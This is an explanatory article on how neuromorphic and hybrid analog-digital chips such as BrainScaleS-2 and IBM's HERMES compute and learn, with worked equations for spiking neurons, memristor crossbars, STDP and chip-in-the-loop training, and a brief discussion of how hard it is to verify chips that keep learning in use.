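# Neuromorphic and hybrid analog-digital processors: how they learn and how far they can be overseen

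## What neuromorphic and hybrid processors are

A neuromorphic processor is a computer chip whose circuits imitate features of nervous systems. It may send signals as brief pulses, as nerve cells do, or hold its memory next to the circuits that use it, or change its own connections while it runs. A hybrid, or mixed-signal, chip does part of its computing with continuous voltages and currents and the rest with ordinary digital logic. Research groups and companies build these chips partly to model brains and partly to run neural networks on little power. Some of the chips keep learning in use, so their later behaviour may depend on the inputs they receive. Whether people can copy, predict or correct such a chip depends a good deal on what it is made of.

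### Digital and analog computing

A digital computer represents information in discrete symbols, in practice 0s and 1s. An abacus is also digital, because its counters are separate. An analog computer represents one quantity by another that varies smoothly, such as a voltage or the position of a pulley. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Analog Computing?* (2024) gives as examples the slide rule and a nineteenth-century machine by William Thomson whose shafts, cranks and pulleys reproduced the equation of the tides. An analog computer works because its builder has arranged its parts to obey the same mathematics as the problem.

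A digital chip adds two numbers by passing their bits through a network of switches. An analog chip can add two currents by joining two wires, because the charge that flows into the junction must flow out. Computing this way could greatly reduce the amount of transistor switching. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), an early statement of the field's aims, Carver Mead estimated that a typical digital operation switched about 10,000 transistors. Most of that switching went into building arithmetic from simple logic gates, even though a few transistors could compute useful functions directly through their physics.

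Analog circuits are less exact than digital ones. A digital circuit restores every signal to a clean 0 or 1 at each step, which removes small disturbances, but error and noise accumulate through a chain of analog stages. Mead (2022), in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, concluded that a practical analog network has to restore its signals every few stages and will therefore be a hybrid. Analog parts also vary, so two transistors made to the same design pass slightly different currents, which engineers call device mismatch. The values that analog circuits hold also drift with time, temperature and wear. Engineers usually compensate by calibrating each circuit, measuring it and adjusting its settings until it behaves roughly as intended.

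### The cost of moving data

Most computers keep the processor and the memory separate, an arrangement associated with the mathematician John von Neumann, so data has to travel between them. Processors have improved faster than the wires and memories that supply them with data. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (Mehonic, Ielmini and colleagues, 2024) describes this traffic, the "von Neumann bottleneck", as the main obstacle to faster and more efficient machines. Mead's 2022 retrospective estimates that moving data around inside a digital chip increases energy use by a factor of more than a thousand, and sending a signal off the chip takes at least a thousand times more energy again.

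The bottleneck is severe for neural networks because they contain so many stored numbers. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) point out in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* that a language model with over a trillion stored numbers needs several terabytes of memory, while a single Nvidia H100 processor carries 80 gigabytes. A brain doesn't separate memory from processing in this way, since much of its memory lies in the same connections that do the computing. Some neuromorphic designers copy this by scattering small blocks of ordinary digital memory among the computing circuits. Others use memory elements that take part in the arithmetic.

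### Neurons, weights and spikes

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs *x* by a number called a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

The weights are the strengths of a network's connections, and they hold most of what the network has learned. In neuromorphic hardware, a synapse circuit stores one weight and applies it to incoming signals.

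In a conventional network, each neuron's output *y* is a number that the computer recalculates at every step. The units of a spiking neural network communicate by spikes, brief pulses that carry information by their timing or frequency. Gebregiorgis, Yousefzadeh and colleagues describe the model that hardware designers use most, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, in *Spike-based neuromorphic computing*. Each arriving spike raises or lowers the neuron's internal voltage by an amount that depends on the connection's weight. Between spikes, the voltage leaks away. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and resets. Every spike has the same shape, so only its occurrence and timing matter. This makes it fairly natural to use a hybrid design, in which analog circuits handle the accumulation and leakage and digital wiring carries the spikes as yes-or-no events.

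In a conventional network, a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough, and the weights then stay fixed during use, or inference. The standard training method, backpropagation, starts from the error at the network's output and works back through every layer, so the change to any one weight depends on signals from far across the network. According to Katti and colleagues, most neuromorphic processors still depend on this kind of training, with conventional hardware calculating the weights and the chip only applying them.

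The brain's connections change through its own activity while it is working, which biologists call plasticity. A chip with on-chip learning imitates this by computing the updates to its connections itself. It typically follows a local learning rule, which uses only signals available at the connection it changes. One well-known rule strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving neuron, and weakens it when the sender fires just after. Another form of plasticity, structural plasticity, removes connections and creates new ones.

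### From Caltech to a loose label

The field grew out of work by Mead and his group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in the 1980s. When a transistor runs below its usual switching voltage, its current rises exponentially with voltage, as it does in a patch of nerve membrane. Mead inferred from this resemblance that engineers could build whole systems on the principles of nervous tissue, with the physics of the devices performing the basic operations. He called these systems neuromorphic.

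Misha Mahowald's silicon retina was an early neuromorphic chip. Resistive links joined each pixel to its six neighbours, so the voltage at each point in the network settled at a weighted average of the light around it. Each pixel output the difference between the light it received and that average, so edges stood out and flat regions faded, much as in a real retina.

Learning entered neuromorphic engineering partly as a way to correct for imprecise components. Under perfectly even light, the chip should have produced a blank image, but mismatches between its transistors produced a random pattern. Mead's group then made a version in which ultraviolet light let charge move on and off an insulated part of each pixel until the outputs evened out. Mead regarded this as the simplest form of learning. In 1990 he concluded more generally that the mechanism that corrects mismatched parts also lets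 a system build its own models from what it encounters.

The word "neuromorphic" has since spread well beyond analog circuits. Mehonic and colleagues observe that its meaning now varies between research communities, and Gebregiorgis and colleagues call its scope "controversial". Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, define neuromorphic computing as a brain-inspired way of designing hardware and algorithms that runs artificial neural networks efficiently. This definition doesn't require analog circuits, or even spikes. But they leave IBM's NorthPole, a chip with brain-inspired features, out of their timeline of the field because neurons are not its basic computing units.

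### Three kinds of hardware, and a digital neighbour

With a label this loose, it helps to ask where a given machine keeps its weights.

Some neuromorphic chips store each weight as a short string of bits in ordinary chip memory, even when their neurons are analog. BrainScaleS-2, a hybrid research chip from Heidelberg University, works this way. Its neuron circuits vary from chip to chip, but its weights are exact numbers that a computer can copy to another chip.

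Arrays of analog memory devices store each weight as the physical state of a material, so knowing the weight requires measuring it. The typical element is a memristor, a device whose electrical resistance depends on the signals it has received. The current through it equals the applied voltage multiplied by its conductance, so the device itself performs the multiplication. A shared wire then adds up the currents from a whole column of devices. IBM's HERMES research chip works this way, with 64 cores of phase-change memory, a material that heating pulses switch between a crystalline and a disordered state with very different resistances.

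Self-assembled materials also do without a circuit diagram. Engineers choose the ingredients and conditions but don't specify the wiring. In a tangle of silver nanowires, for instance, electrical junctions form wherever wires cross. Abreu (2023), in *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming*, describes this general approach as growing a computing device that nobody has explicitly designed.

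Purely digital neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi 2 and the University of Manchester's SpiNNaker, have spiking neurons, but digital logic or software calculates what each neuron does. In *Digital neuromorphic technology* (2023), Furber, who works on SpiNNaker, credits this approach with consistent, repeatable behaviour and access to the most advanced manufacturing, but acknowledges that analog circuits are inherently more energy-efficient and closer to biology. Some veterans of analog design have become blunter about this trade-off. Tobi Delbruck of ETH Zurich, writing in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), judges that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back" while digital chips could still be designed at great complexity, though he still sees a place for mixed-signal circuits close to the sensors.

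Digital chips can still learn in use. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) lists Loihi and Loihi 2 as having programmable on-chip plasticity, and IBM's TrueNorth, also fully digital, as having none. Whether a chip is analog and whether it learns in use are separate questions, and both affect how far anyone can oversee it.

### Designing a learning process and designing its result

Engineers can design the circuits and the learning rule for hardware meant to learn as a brain does. By 1990 Mead's group alone had made hundreds of test chips and several dozen complete systems, and on Loihi a user can program the plasticity rule. It is much harder to specify in advance what the hardware will compute once it has learned.

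*Neuromorphic Programming* (Abreu and Pedersen, 2024) describes programming as a process that begins with an intention. Someone turns the intention into a specification, a formal statement of what the machine should compute, and then writes a program that determines how the machine computes it. Machine learning changes the last step. In supervised learning, the specification is a set of examples and a measure of error, and an algorithm searches for weights that make the error on the examples low enough. Nobody specifies what the system should do on inputs unlike the examples, and Abreu and Pedersen accept that it may do something no human anticipated.

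A local learning rule can leave even less specified, though not always. Oja's rule, one of the simplest, changes each weight of a neuron by

Δ*w*ⱼ = *η* *y* (*x*ⱼ − *y* *w*ⱼ)

where *x*ⱼ is the input on that connection, *y* is the neuron's output and *η* sets the speed of learning. The product of *x*ⱼ and *y* strengthens connections that are active when the neuron is active. Left alone, it would make the weights grow without limit, and the subtracted term holds them in check. For a neuron that merely sums its weighted inputs, with inputs that average zero, mathematics settles the outcome: the weights line up with the direction in which the inputs vary most. So the designer knows what kind of thing the neuron will find. The actual weights still depend on the data that arrive.

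That guarantee covers one very simple neuron. Gebregiorgis and colleagues report that most local rules of this family have failed to produce interesting functions in deep spiking networks. Abreu argues that, for networks in general, running the network is often the only way to find out what behaviour a local rule produces, which leaves room for exceptions like Oja's rule. Conventional software avoids this problem because programmers build it from parts they can understand separately, but neuromorphic programming has no equivalent yet. Abreu conjectures that the obstacle may be fundamental to physical systems that can compute. Designers can also work backwards by adjusting the local rules until the network meets some constraint on its behaviour, which secures the constraint in the conditions they tried.

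Abreu and Pedersen write about programming, not safety, but their work has a fairly direct consequence for control. Testing a conventional network provides information about every copy with the same fixed weights, whereas a chip that learns in use will change after it is tested. To vouch for the chip's later behaviour, the tester must show either that learning will not alter the function that matters or that a model of the machine correctly includes the changes. Describing the learning rule is not enough if nobody can work out what changes it will produce.

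Ordinary neural networks share part of this difficulty, since nobody specifies in advance what their weights will compute. Chips with fixed weights trained elsewhere raise no special problem of this kind. The hard cases are chips that keep learning, and how hard they are depends partly on the hardware. An operator could halt a digital learning chip and read its weights exactly, even without understanding them, because every bit is accessible in principle. In analog and mixed-signal systems, an observer can often read only part of the state, which Abreu and Pedersen identify as a key difficulty for computations that change over time.

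## How a hybrid chip computes

In BrainScaleS-2, spikes travel between neurons as digital messages. A synapse circuit converts each message into an electric current, and the receiving neuron sends a digital message of its own only if it reaches its threshold. Chips built around memristor arrays also convert between digital and analog, but they convert numbers instead of spikes, which takes much more circuitry.

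### One spike through BrainScaleS-2

The full chip has 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapse circuits, so each neuron has a column of 256 synapses. Horizontal wires carry incoming spikes along the rows of this grid, and vertical wires collect the synapses' output and carry it to the neurons. *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2020) describes what happens where the wires cross.

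A spike on the chip carries only the address of the neuron that sent it. Digital routing logic passes it to the synapse rows that the user has chosen. Up to 64 neurons can share one row by taking turns, and six bits of the address identify which one fired. If neuron 37 fires, the row carries the bits 100101, and every synapse in the row compares them with six bits in its own memory. Only synapses that hold 37 produce a current. The user can therefore change which neurons connect by writing new addresses to the synapses' memory, without changing the wiring.

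The current pulse lasts about 4 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and its height is proportional to the synapse's weight, a six-bit number from 0 to 63. The row needs another 4 nanoseconds to change the address, which limits it to 125 million spikes per second. The user sets each row either to excite or to inhibit its neurons, so the weights don't need a sign.

From here on the signal is analog. The pulses from all the synapses in a column add up on one long wire, whose capacitance spreads each 4-nanosecond pulse into a current that fades over a few microseconds. This current flows onto the membrane capacitor, which stores charge as a nerve cell's membrane does. The capacitor behaves as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. After each spike, the circuit holds it at a reset voltage for a short refractory period. Digital logic aligns the spike with an 8-nanosecond clock, attaches the neuron's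 address and passes it to the router, which sends it to other synapses or off the chip for recording.

### The neuron equation

In its simpler setting, the membrane voltage *V* follows the leaky integrate-and-fire equation:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = −*g* (*V* − *V*_leak) + *I*

Here *C* is the capacitance, the amount of charge needed to raise the voltage by one volt, and d*V*/d*t* is the rate at which the voltage changes. Their product is the net current onto the capacitor. *I* is the current from the synapses. The remaining term, the leak, pulls the voltage towards its resting value *V*_leak, and pulls harder the further away the voltage is. The leak conductance *g* sets the strength of that pull. The voltage obeys this equation physically, much as a cooling cup of tea obeys the law of cooling. Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022), in *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid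 Plasticity*, stress that no part of the chip solves it numerically while the network runs.

With no input, the voltage decays back to rest with a time constant τ = *C*/*g*, the time it takes to cover about 63% of the distance. A steady current pushes it towards a level *I*/*g* above rest. A neuron that starts at rest will have climbed this far after time *t*:

*V* − *V*_leak = (*I*/*g*) (1 − e^(−*t*/τ))

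Take a time constant of 10 microseconds and a steady drive *I*/*g* of 20 millivolts, and put the threshold 15 millivolts above rest. (The voltages are illustrative.) The neuron fires when 20 (1 − e^(−*t*/10)) reaches 15, so

*t* = 10 · ln(20/5) ≈ 13.9 microseconds.

If the reset returns the voltage to rest and the refractory period is negligible, the neuron will keep firing at this interval, about 72,000 times a second. Cutting the drive by a fifth, to 16 millivolts, doubles the wait for the first spike to 10 · ln(16/1) ≈ 27.7 microseconds. Below 15 millivolts, the neuron never fires. Small analog errors can therefore change spike times a lot when the drive is near the threshold, which is part of why mismatch between neuron circuits matters.

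### What the adaptive exponential model adds

BrainScaleS-2 can also switch in two further currents, which turn the equation into the adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = −*g* (*V* − *V*_leak) + *g*Δ e^((*V* − *V*_T)/Δ) + *I* − *w*

The exponential term is tiny while the voltage is well below a soft threshold *V*_T. Above it, the term grows so fast that the voltage runs away upwards without further input, as it does at the start of a biological spike. Δ sets how abrupt this is. The other addition, *w*, is an adaptation current that works against the input and has an equation of its own:

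τ_w d*w*/d*t* = *a* (*V* − *V*_leak) − *w*

It fades with time constant τ_w, follows the voltage with strength *a*, and jumps by a fixed amount *b* whenever the neuron fires.

The earlier example shows the effect if we leave out the exponential term, set *a* to zero, and assume that each spike adds enough *w* to reduce the drive by 2 millivolts, with almost no fading between spikes. The first spike still takes 13.9 microseconds, but the second takes another 17.9 and the third another 27.7. The remaining drive is then 14 millivolts, too little to reach the threshold, so the neuron stays silent until *w* has faded. A plain integrate-and-fire neuron would have kept firing at a constant rate.

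Other settings make the same circuit fire in regular bursts, or fire once and stop. Pehle's group got regular bursting from all 128 neurons they tested for it. But each neuron has 24 analog settings, and most combinations are useless. In *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), Kaiser, Müller and Schemmel varied seven of the settings at random on a single neuron. About 98% of the trials produced either no spikes or more than 40 in a 1.6-millisecond recording.

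### Why it runs a thousand times faster than biology

A biological neuron with a time constant of 10 milliseconds would behave like the neuron in the example, only a thousand times more slowly. The time constant is *C*/*g*. The chip's capacitors charge and discharge quickly because the capacitances are small and the currents comparatively large, as Cramer, Billaudelle and colleagues explain in *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing* (2022).

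Designers can choose how fast analog neurons run. In *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems*, Mendolia, Wen and colleagues (2025) use a leakage current of about 2 picoamperes (trillionths of an ampere) and calculate time constants of 9 to 143 milliseconds, close to those of real neurons. The first-generation BrainScaleS aimed to run 10,000 times faster than real neurons. *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* notes the drawback that such a speed-up raises all spike rates by the same factor, so the communication system has to be that much faster too.

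The chip's speed is valuable for experiments that need many repetitions. Pehle and colleagues evolved a small network that steered a simulated insect back to its nest, testing 1,000 candidates in each of 200 generations. This took about 12 hours on the chip and would have taken 448 days at biological speed. The speed is less convenient when the chip controls a robot. The group also built a fast mechanical arm for it to control, using actuators like those in hard drives, but even that was too slow for the chip's natural timescale.

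Users also can't interrupt the analog circuits' dynamics or repeat them exactly, as Müller, Arnold and colleagues warn in *A scalable approach to modeling on accelerated neuromorphic hardware* (2022). A digital processor can calculate one neuron, store the result and reuse the same circuit for another. An analog neuron's capacitor always holds the state of that one neuron, so in spiking mode a larger network needs more physical circuits.

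### Joining chips together

In *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025) connect the chips through field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), digital chips whose logic engineers can reconfigure. Each BrainScaleS-2 chip has its own FPGA, and a central FPGA links up to twelve of them. A spike travels from its chip to that chip's FPGA, through the central FPGA to the receiving chip's FPGA, and on to the receiving chip's synapses. Lookup tables translate the spike's address on the way.

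A full case will hold 24 chips, with about 12,000 neurons and 3 million synapses. Ilmberger and Schemmel measured a four-chip prototype, in which a spike took 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to travel between chips. At 1,000 times biological speed, that corresponds to a biological delay of about a millisecond, roughly a tenth of a typical membrane time constant. They expect the design to extend to at least 120 chips, or about 61,000 neurons. The older BrainScaleS wafer would still be larger, with nearly 200,000 neurons and about 44 million synapses according to *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026).

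The FPGAs are a stopgap, and the 24 in a full case draw roughly 400 watts, more than ten times what the neuromorphic chips need. *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (Heinemann and Schemmel, 2026) proposes replacing them with small dedicated routing chips, which in simulation pass a spike on in 16 nanoseconds.

The design sends spikes without error correction, and congested links may drop them. A network of this kind should tolerate losing a few spikes, but delaying one until the link clears would change its timing, which is the only information it carries. Weights, settings and messages between processors have to arrive intact, so the link checks them for errors and resends any that fail.

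### Multiplying with a crossbar

A memristor crossbar dispenses with membrane voltages and computes the weighted sums of a conventional neural network. It is a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. Each device multiplies a voltage by its conductance (the inverse of its resistance), and each column wire adds up the currents. If row *i* has voltage *V*ᵢ, and the device between row *i* and column *j* has conductance *G*ᵢⱼ, the current out of column *j* is

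*I*ⱼ = *G*₁ⱼ*V*₁ + *G*₂ⱼ*V*₂ + … + *G*ₙⱼ*V*ₙ

This is the sum an artificial neuron computes, with conductances as the weights. A grid of two rows and two columns is enough to show how it works. The conductances below are in microsiemens (µS), and a conductance of 1 µS passes one microampere per volt.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.1 volts | 10 µS | 30 µS |
| Row 2, at 0.2 volts | 20 µS | 5 µS |

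Column 1 delivers 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 microamperes, and column 2 delivers 0.1 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 4 microamperes. All four multiplications and both additions happen at once. In the same way, a core of IBM's HERMES chip, with 256 rows and 256 columns, performs 65,536 multiplications at once.

A conductance can't be negative, so HERMES uses four phase-change devices for each weight, two for positive values and two for negative ones. The current through a real memristor also isn't exactly proportional to the voltage, so *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) recommends keeping the voltage constant and expressing each input as the length of a pulse, which is also how HERMES works. In the example, both rows would receive 0.1 volts, row 1 for 100 nanoseconds and row 2 for 200. The columns would then collect charges of 0.5 and 0.4 picocoulombs, in the same ratio of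 5 to 4.

The same principle works without memristors. BrainScaleS-2 can switch off the leak and the threshold of its neurons, so that each one only accumulates charge. The length of an input pulse represents the input, the height of the current represents the digitally stored weight, and the final voltage represents the weighted sum. No neuron has to keep its state afterwards, so the chip can work through a large network piece by piece. A self-assembled nanowire network obeys the same circuit laws, but it has no designed rows and columns, so there is no table of conductances to fill in beforehand.

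### What the digital parts do

Much of a hybrid chip is digital. On BrainScaleS-2, digital memory holds the weights, the addresses and each neuron's 24 settings. The chip converts each setting, a whole number between 0 and 1022, into a voltage or current on a small capacitor, which it keeps refreshing from the stored value. An operator therefore has an exact record of every neuron's settings, though two neurons with identical settings still behave slightly differently.

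Two small embedded processors each serve half of the chip. They read voltages and other analog measurements through converters, process them with ordinary programs, and write back new weights, addresses or settings while the analog network keeps running. Most of the learning rule runs on these processors. They can also simulate the network's environment, as they did for the simulated insect. Schemmel and colleagues now regard the analog core as an accelerator attached to these processors. Outside the chip, an FPGA delivers input spikes and commands with timing accurate to about 10 nanoseconds. Rewriting the whole configuration takes around 100 milliseconds, which at the chip's speed is equivalent to 100 seconds of biological time.

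*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes HERMES, a chip that keeps the weights in place and sends only each layer's results over digital links. Digital units in each core correct the converters' errors, apply the neuron's function *f* and round the result to eight bits for the next core. Eight larger units handle the extra arithmetic for networks that process sequences.

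The two chips thus cross between digital and analog at different points and with different precision:

| Chip and mode | Input | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-2, spiking | A spike with a source address | 6 digital bits | A spike, timed to 8 nanoseconds |
| BrainScaleS-2, multiplying | 5 bits, as pulse length | 6 digital bits | 8 bits |
| HERMES | 8 bits, as pulse length | 4 analog devices, worth 3 to 4 bits | 12 bits each for the positive and negative parts, then rounded to 8 |

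### What each conversion costs

Converting a membrane voltage into a spike is simple because the threshold circuit registers only that the voltage has crossed a set level. Rounding the spike time in the earlier example to the nearest tick of an 8-nanosecond clock would change it by less than 0.1%.

Converting a sum to a digital number is harder. If each device can take *L* distinct levels and *N* devices feed one column, the converter needs about log₂*N* + log₂*L* bits to tell all the possible sums apart. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) gives an example with 32 levels and 256 rows, which requires 5 + 8 = 13 bits, although each device stores only 5. Once electrical noise limits the converter's precision, each additional bit roughly quadruples its energy use, so going from 8 bits to 13 would multiply it by about a thousand. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses* assumes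 that energy only doubles per bit, which gives a factor of 32. Both estimates provide a strong reason to keep arrays small, although smaller arrays require more conversions for the same network.

Converters can take up to 60% of the energy in current analog in-memory chips, according to *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Kavishwar and Shanbhag, 2025), which argues that designers have been using more precision than they need. For example, suppose a chip adds 256 products of random bits, each equal to 1 a quarter of the time. The sum could be anything from 0 to 256, but it averages 64 with a standard deviation of about 7, so nearly every result falls between 43 and 85. A converter can concentrate its levels in that range. In simulations of a chip with ordinary memory cells, the paper's method used three fewer bits than earlier methods and was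 more accurate. Memristor arrays distort their signals in further ways, so the saving may not carry over in full.

On HERMES, greater precision takes more energy. The chip can process all combinations of positive and negative inputs and weights in one pass, at 9.76 trillion operations per joule, or in four separate passes, which is more accurate but lowers efficiency to 2.48 trillion operations per joule. Le Gallo and colleagues ran all their experiments in the four-pass mode, so the lower efficiency figure is the one that applies to their accuracy results.

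Storing a weight also involves a conversion, from a number to a conductance. HERMES sends a pulse to a phase-change device, reads the conductance, adjusts the next pulse, and repeats until the value is close enough or 30 rounds have passed. On a standard image-recognition test, the chip scored 92.81%, against 93.67% in software. Most of the gap came from errors in the stored weights, while rounding signals to eight bits accounted for 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

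BrainScaleS-2 doesn't have that problem, but its readout is slow. In *Demonstrating Analog Inference on the BrainScaleS-2 Mobile System*, Stradmann, Billaudelle and colleagues (2021) calculate that its synapses could perform 32.8 trillion operations per second if nothing else limited their speed. A full cycle of accumulating, reading and resetting takes about 5 microseconds, which reduces this to 52 billion. When they used the chip to detect an irregular heartbeat in medical recordings, it performed 477 million operations per second.

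In the same experiment, analog computing used little of the system's energy. The chip used 0.19 millijoules per recording, split roughly equally among the analog circuits, the digital circuits, and input and output. The whole portable system used 1.56 millijoules. Even an analog core that consumed nothing would have reduced the total by less than 5%.

The loss of accuracy on BrainScaleS-2 is easier to repair. In an early test, Schemmel and colleagues trained a network in software to recognise handwritten digits with 97.43% accuracy. They then rounded its weights to 6 bits and its inputs to 5 bits and ran it on the chip, where it scored 92.48%. They attributed the drop mostly to the remaining differences between circuits. Pehle and colleagues later reported 98.0% for a network they trained with the chip in the loop, and 98.1% for the same model on an ordinary processor with 6-bit weights.

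## How the circuits learn connection strengths

A conventional computer calculated the weights for all the image-recognition results in the last section. A chip that learns by itself needs a rule that its own circuits can carry out. The oldest candidates come from neuroscience and are fairly easy to build, but they can't train a circuit to produce a chosen result. Much of the later research is on rules that can do this without an outside computer calculating the weights, and so far they have worked only in small circuits.

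### Spike-timing-dependent plasticity

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is the timing rule mentioned in the first section. Biologists established it in real synapses in the late 1990s, according to Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroTrain*, a survey of learning rules for spiking networks. The change shrinks roughly exponentially with the gap Δ*t* between the two spikes:

Δ*w* = +*A* e^(−Δ*t*/τ) if the sending neuron fired first

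Δ*w* = −*A* e^(−Δ*t*/τ) if the receiving neuron fired first

Here *A* is the largest possible change and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. Take a weight of 30 on BrainScaleS-2's scale of 0 to 63, with *A* = 4 and τ = 20 microseconds (illustrative values). If the sender fires 5 microseconds before the receiver, the change is 4 × e^(−0.25) ≈ 3.1, and the weight rises to 33. If the receiver fires 5 microseconds before the sender, the weight falls to 27. With a gap of 40 microseconds, the change is only 0.54, about half the smallest step the digital memory can store.

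The rule suits hardware because a synapse circuit doesn't have to store spike times. Each spike can leave a small charge that leaks away exponentially, and the charge remaining when the other neuron fires is already proportional to the required change in connection strength.

STDP can discover structure in data without labels. Caviglia and colleagues describe a two-layer spiking network that reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits this way. Besides the timing rule, the network also needed its neurons to inhibit one another, compete to respond, and adjust their own thresholds.

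The STDP formula has no term for the network's task, so a neuron becomes selective for whatever pattern keeps recurring in its input. A chip installed to detect a failing bearing might instead become selective for the sound of the ventilation fan, which occurs far more often.

STDP also tends to produce runaway growth in connection strengths. A stronger connection makes the receiver more likely to fire just after the sender, which strengthens the connection again. Oja's rule would have the same problem without its subtracted term, which limits the weights.

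### Homeostasis and reward

Brains counter this runaway growth with homeostasis, slower processes that keep activity within a working range. Spilger, Müller and Schemmel (2024), in *Integrating programmable plasticity in experiment descriptions for analog neuromorphic hardware*, tested a very simple version on BrainScaleS-2:

Δ*w* = sign(*ν*_target − *ν*)

where *ν* is the neuron's firing rate. If the neuron fires too rarely, its weights go up by one step, and if it fires too often they go down by one. A change proportional to the error would be gentler, but near the target it would round to zero on a chip with 6-bit weights. The cost of using full steps is that the weights may keep hopping up and down after they have reached the right level.

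Homeostasis keeps a network active but gives it no purpose. For that, researchers add a third signal to the two spikes, often a reward. A well-timed pair of spikes then leaves the weight alone and only marks the synapse with a fading eligibility trace *e*. When the reward *R* arrives, it turns the trace into a change:

Δ*w* = *η* (*R* − *R̄*) *e*

*R̄* is the reward expected from the network's past experience, and *η* again sets the speed of learning. Subtracting *R̄* means that a worse-than-usual result weakens the connections that led to it. Without the subtraction, if every reward were positive, the rule would strengthen every correlation whether or not it had helped, and would reduce to plain STDP.

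Researchers have used such rules to keep simple robots in lane and steer them to targets. But the reward arrives late and is a single number for the whole network, so it doesn't indicate what any neuron should have done differently. Caviglia and colleagues conclude that the fully local versions remain limited to shallow networks and simple tasks.

### Hybrid plasticity on BrainScaleS-2

A designer can build such rules into fixed logic. Kumaresan and Sivasubramani (2026), in *Design and Development of a Neuromorphic Silicon Suite*, did so for a small digital controller that looks up the STDP curve in a table and has a reward mode, though they have tested it only in simulation. BrainScaleS-2 instead uses what its designers call hybrid plasticity, in which analog circuits make the measurements and a program uses them to calculate changes in connection strength.

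Each synapse circuit contains analog sensors that accumulate two totals, one for pairs of spikes in which the sender fired first and one for pairs in which the receiver did. This is the part that takes a lot of computation to simulate, because it happens at every synapse all the time. At set intervals, the two embedded processors convert the totals to numbers, many synapses at once, and calculate new weights from them. They can also use the neurons' spike counts in this calculation. The program they run can also rewire the chip by writing new addresses.

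An STDP program might subtract the second total from the first. A reward rule multiplies the result by a number that the program receives or calculates. Because the rule is ordinary C++ code, a user can replace it without changing the chip.

The processors can read only accumulated totals, not the times of individual spikes. Each has 16 kilobytes of memory, and if one update takes too long, the scheduler skips some of the updates waiting behind it. An outside computer compiles the program and loads it before the run, and the FPGA sends the start signal and stores any records, but the chip calculates the updates itself. The user can choose which quantities the program records at each update, so this form of learning can leave an exact digital log.

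### Why backpropagation fits badly

Hybrid plasticity lets a designer choose the learning rule, but the designer still has to find one that makes a large network do something useful. This requires a way to solve the credit assignment problem, which is to determine which weights should change, and in which direction, when the output is wrong.

A chain of two connections shows the difficulty. An input of 1 passes through weight *w*₁ and then *w*₂, so the output is *w*₁*w*₂. Suppose *w*₁ is 0.5 and the output is too low by 1. Raising *w*₁ raises the output if *w*₂ is +2, but lowers it further if *w*₂ is −2. The input and the error are the same in both cases, but the correct change to *w*₁ depends on the sign of *w*₂, which is stored at a different synapse.

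Backpropagation solves this by sending the errors backwards through the same weights that carried the signals forwards. The error signal for a neuron *j* inside the network is

*δ*ⱼ = *f*′ⱼ (*w*₁ⱼ*δ*₁ + *w*₂ⱼ*δ*₂ + … + *w*ₙⱼ*δ*ₙ)

where *δ*₁ to *δ*ₙ belong to the neurons that *j* sends to, *w*ₖⱼ is the weight from *j* to neuron *k*, and *f*′ⱼ is the slope of neuron *j*'s function at its present input. Each weight into *j* then changes by *η**δ*ⱼ times the input on that connection.

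Backpropagation is hard to apply to spiking neurons because their output has no useful slope. A slightly larger input usually doesn't change whether a neuron fires, except at the threshold, where the output jumps from no spike to a spike. Present outputs also depend on earlier spikes, so backpropagation has to run back through time as well as through the layers, which requires a stored history of the network's activity. On analog circuits, it also needs an accurate mathematical model of each neuron, which is hard to get because of device mismatch.

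Memristor crossbars don't have the spiking problem, but an inference chip sends signals through the array in only one direction. Backpropagation would also have to send signals the other way, driving the columns and reading the rows, which would require a second bank of converters. Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses*, using measurements from phase-change devices and a task of recognising house numbers. Eight-bit converters were good enough for the forward signals, but using them for the backward signals lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points. With six-bit backward converters, the network did little better than guessing.

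### Training with the chip in the loop

The most practical method is to run the network on the chip and backpropagation on an ordinary computer. Cramer and colleagues did this on BrainScaleS-2. The chip runs the network on a batch of examples, and the computer records its activity. The computer then puts those recordings into a mathematical model of the network and works backwards through the model to calculate new weights. Because spikes have no usable slope, it substitutes a smooth artificial one, called a surrogate gradient. It rounds the new weights, writes them to the chip and starts the next batch.

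Because the outputs come from the real circuits, the weights adapt to that chip's mismatches, as far as the recordings capture them. But a computer does everything except the forward computation. Saponati, De Luca and colleagues (2025) object in *A feedback control optimizer for online and hardware-aware training* that the computer has to store the chip's activity, wait for the run to end and reconfigure the network at every step. In their view, this rules the method out for a device that should learn while it works.

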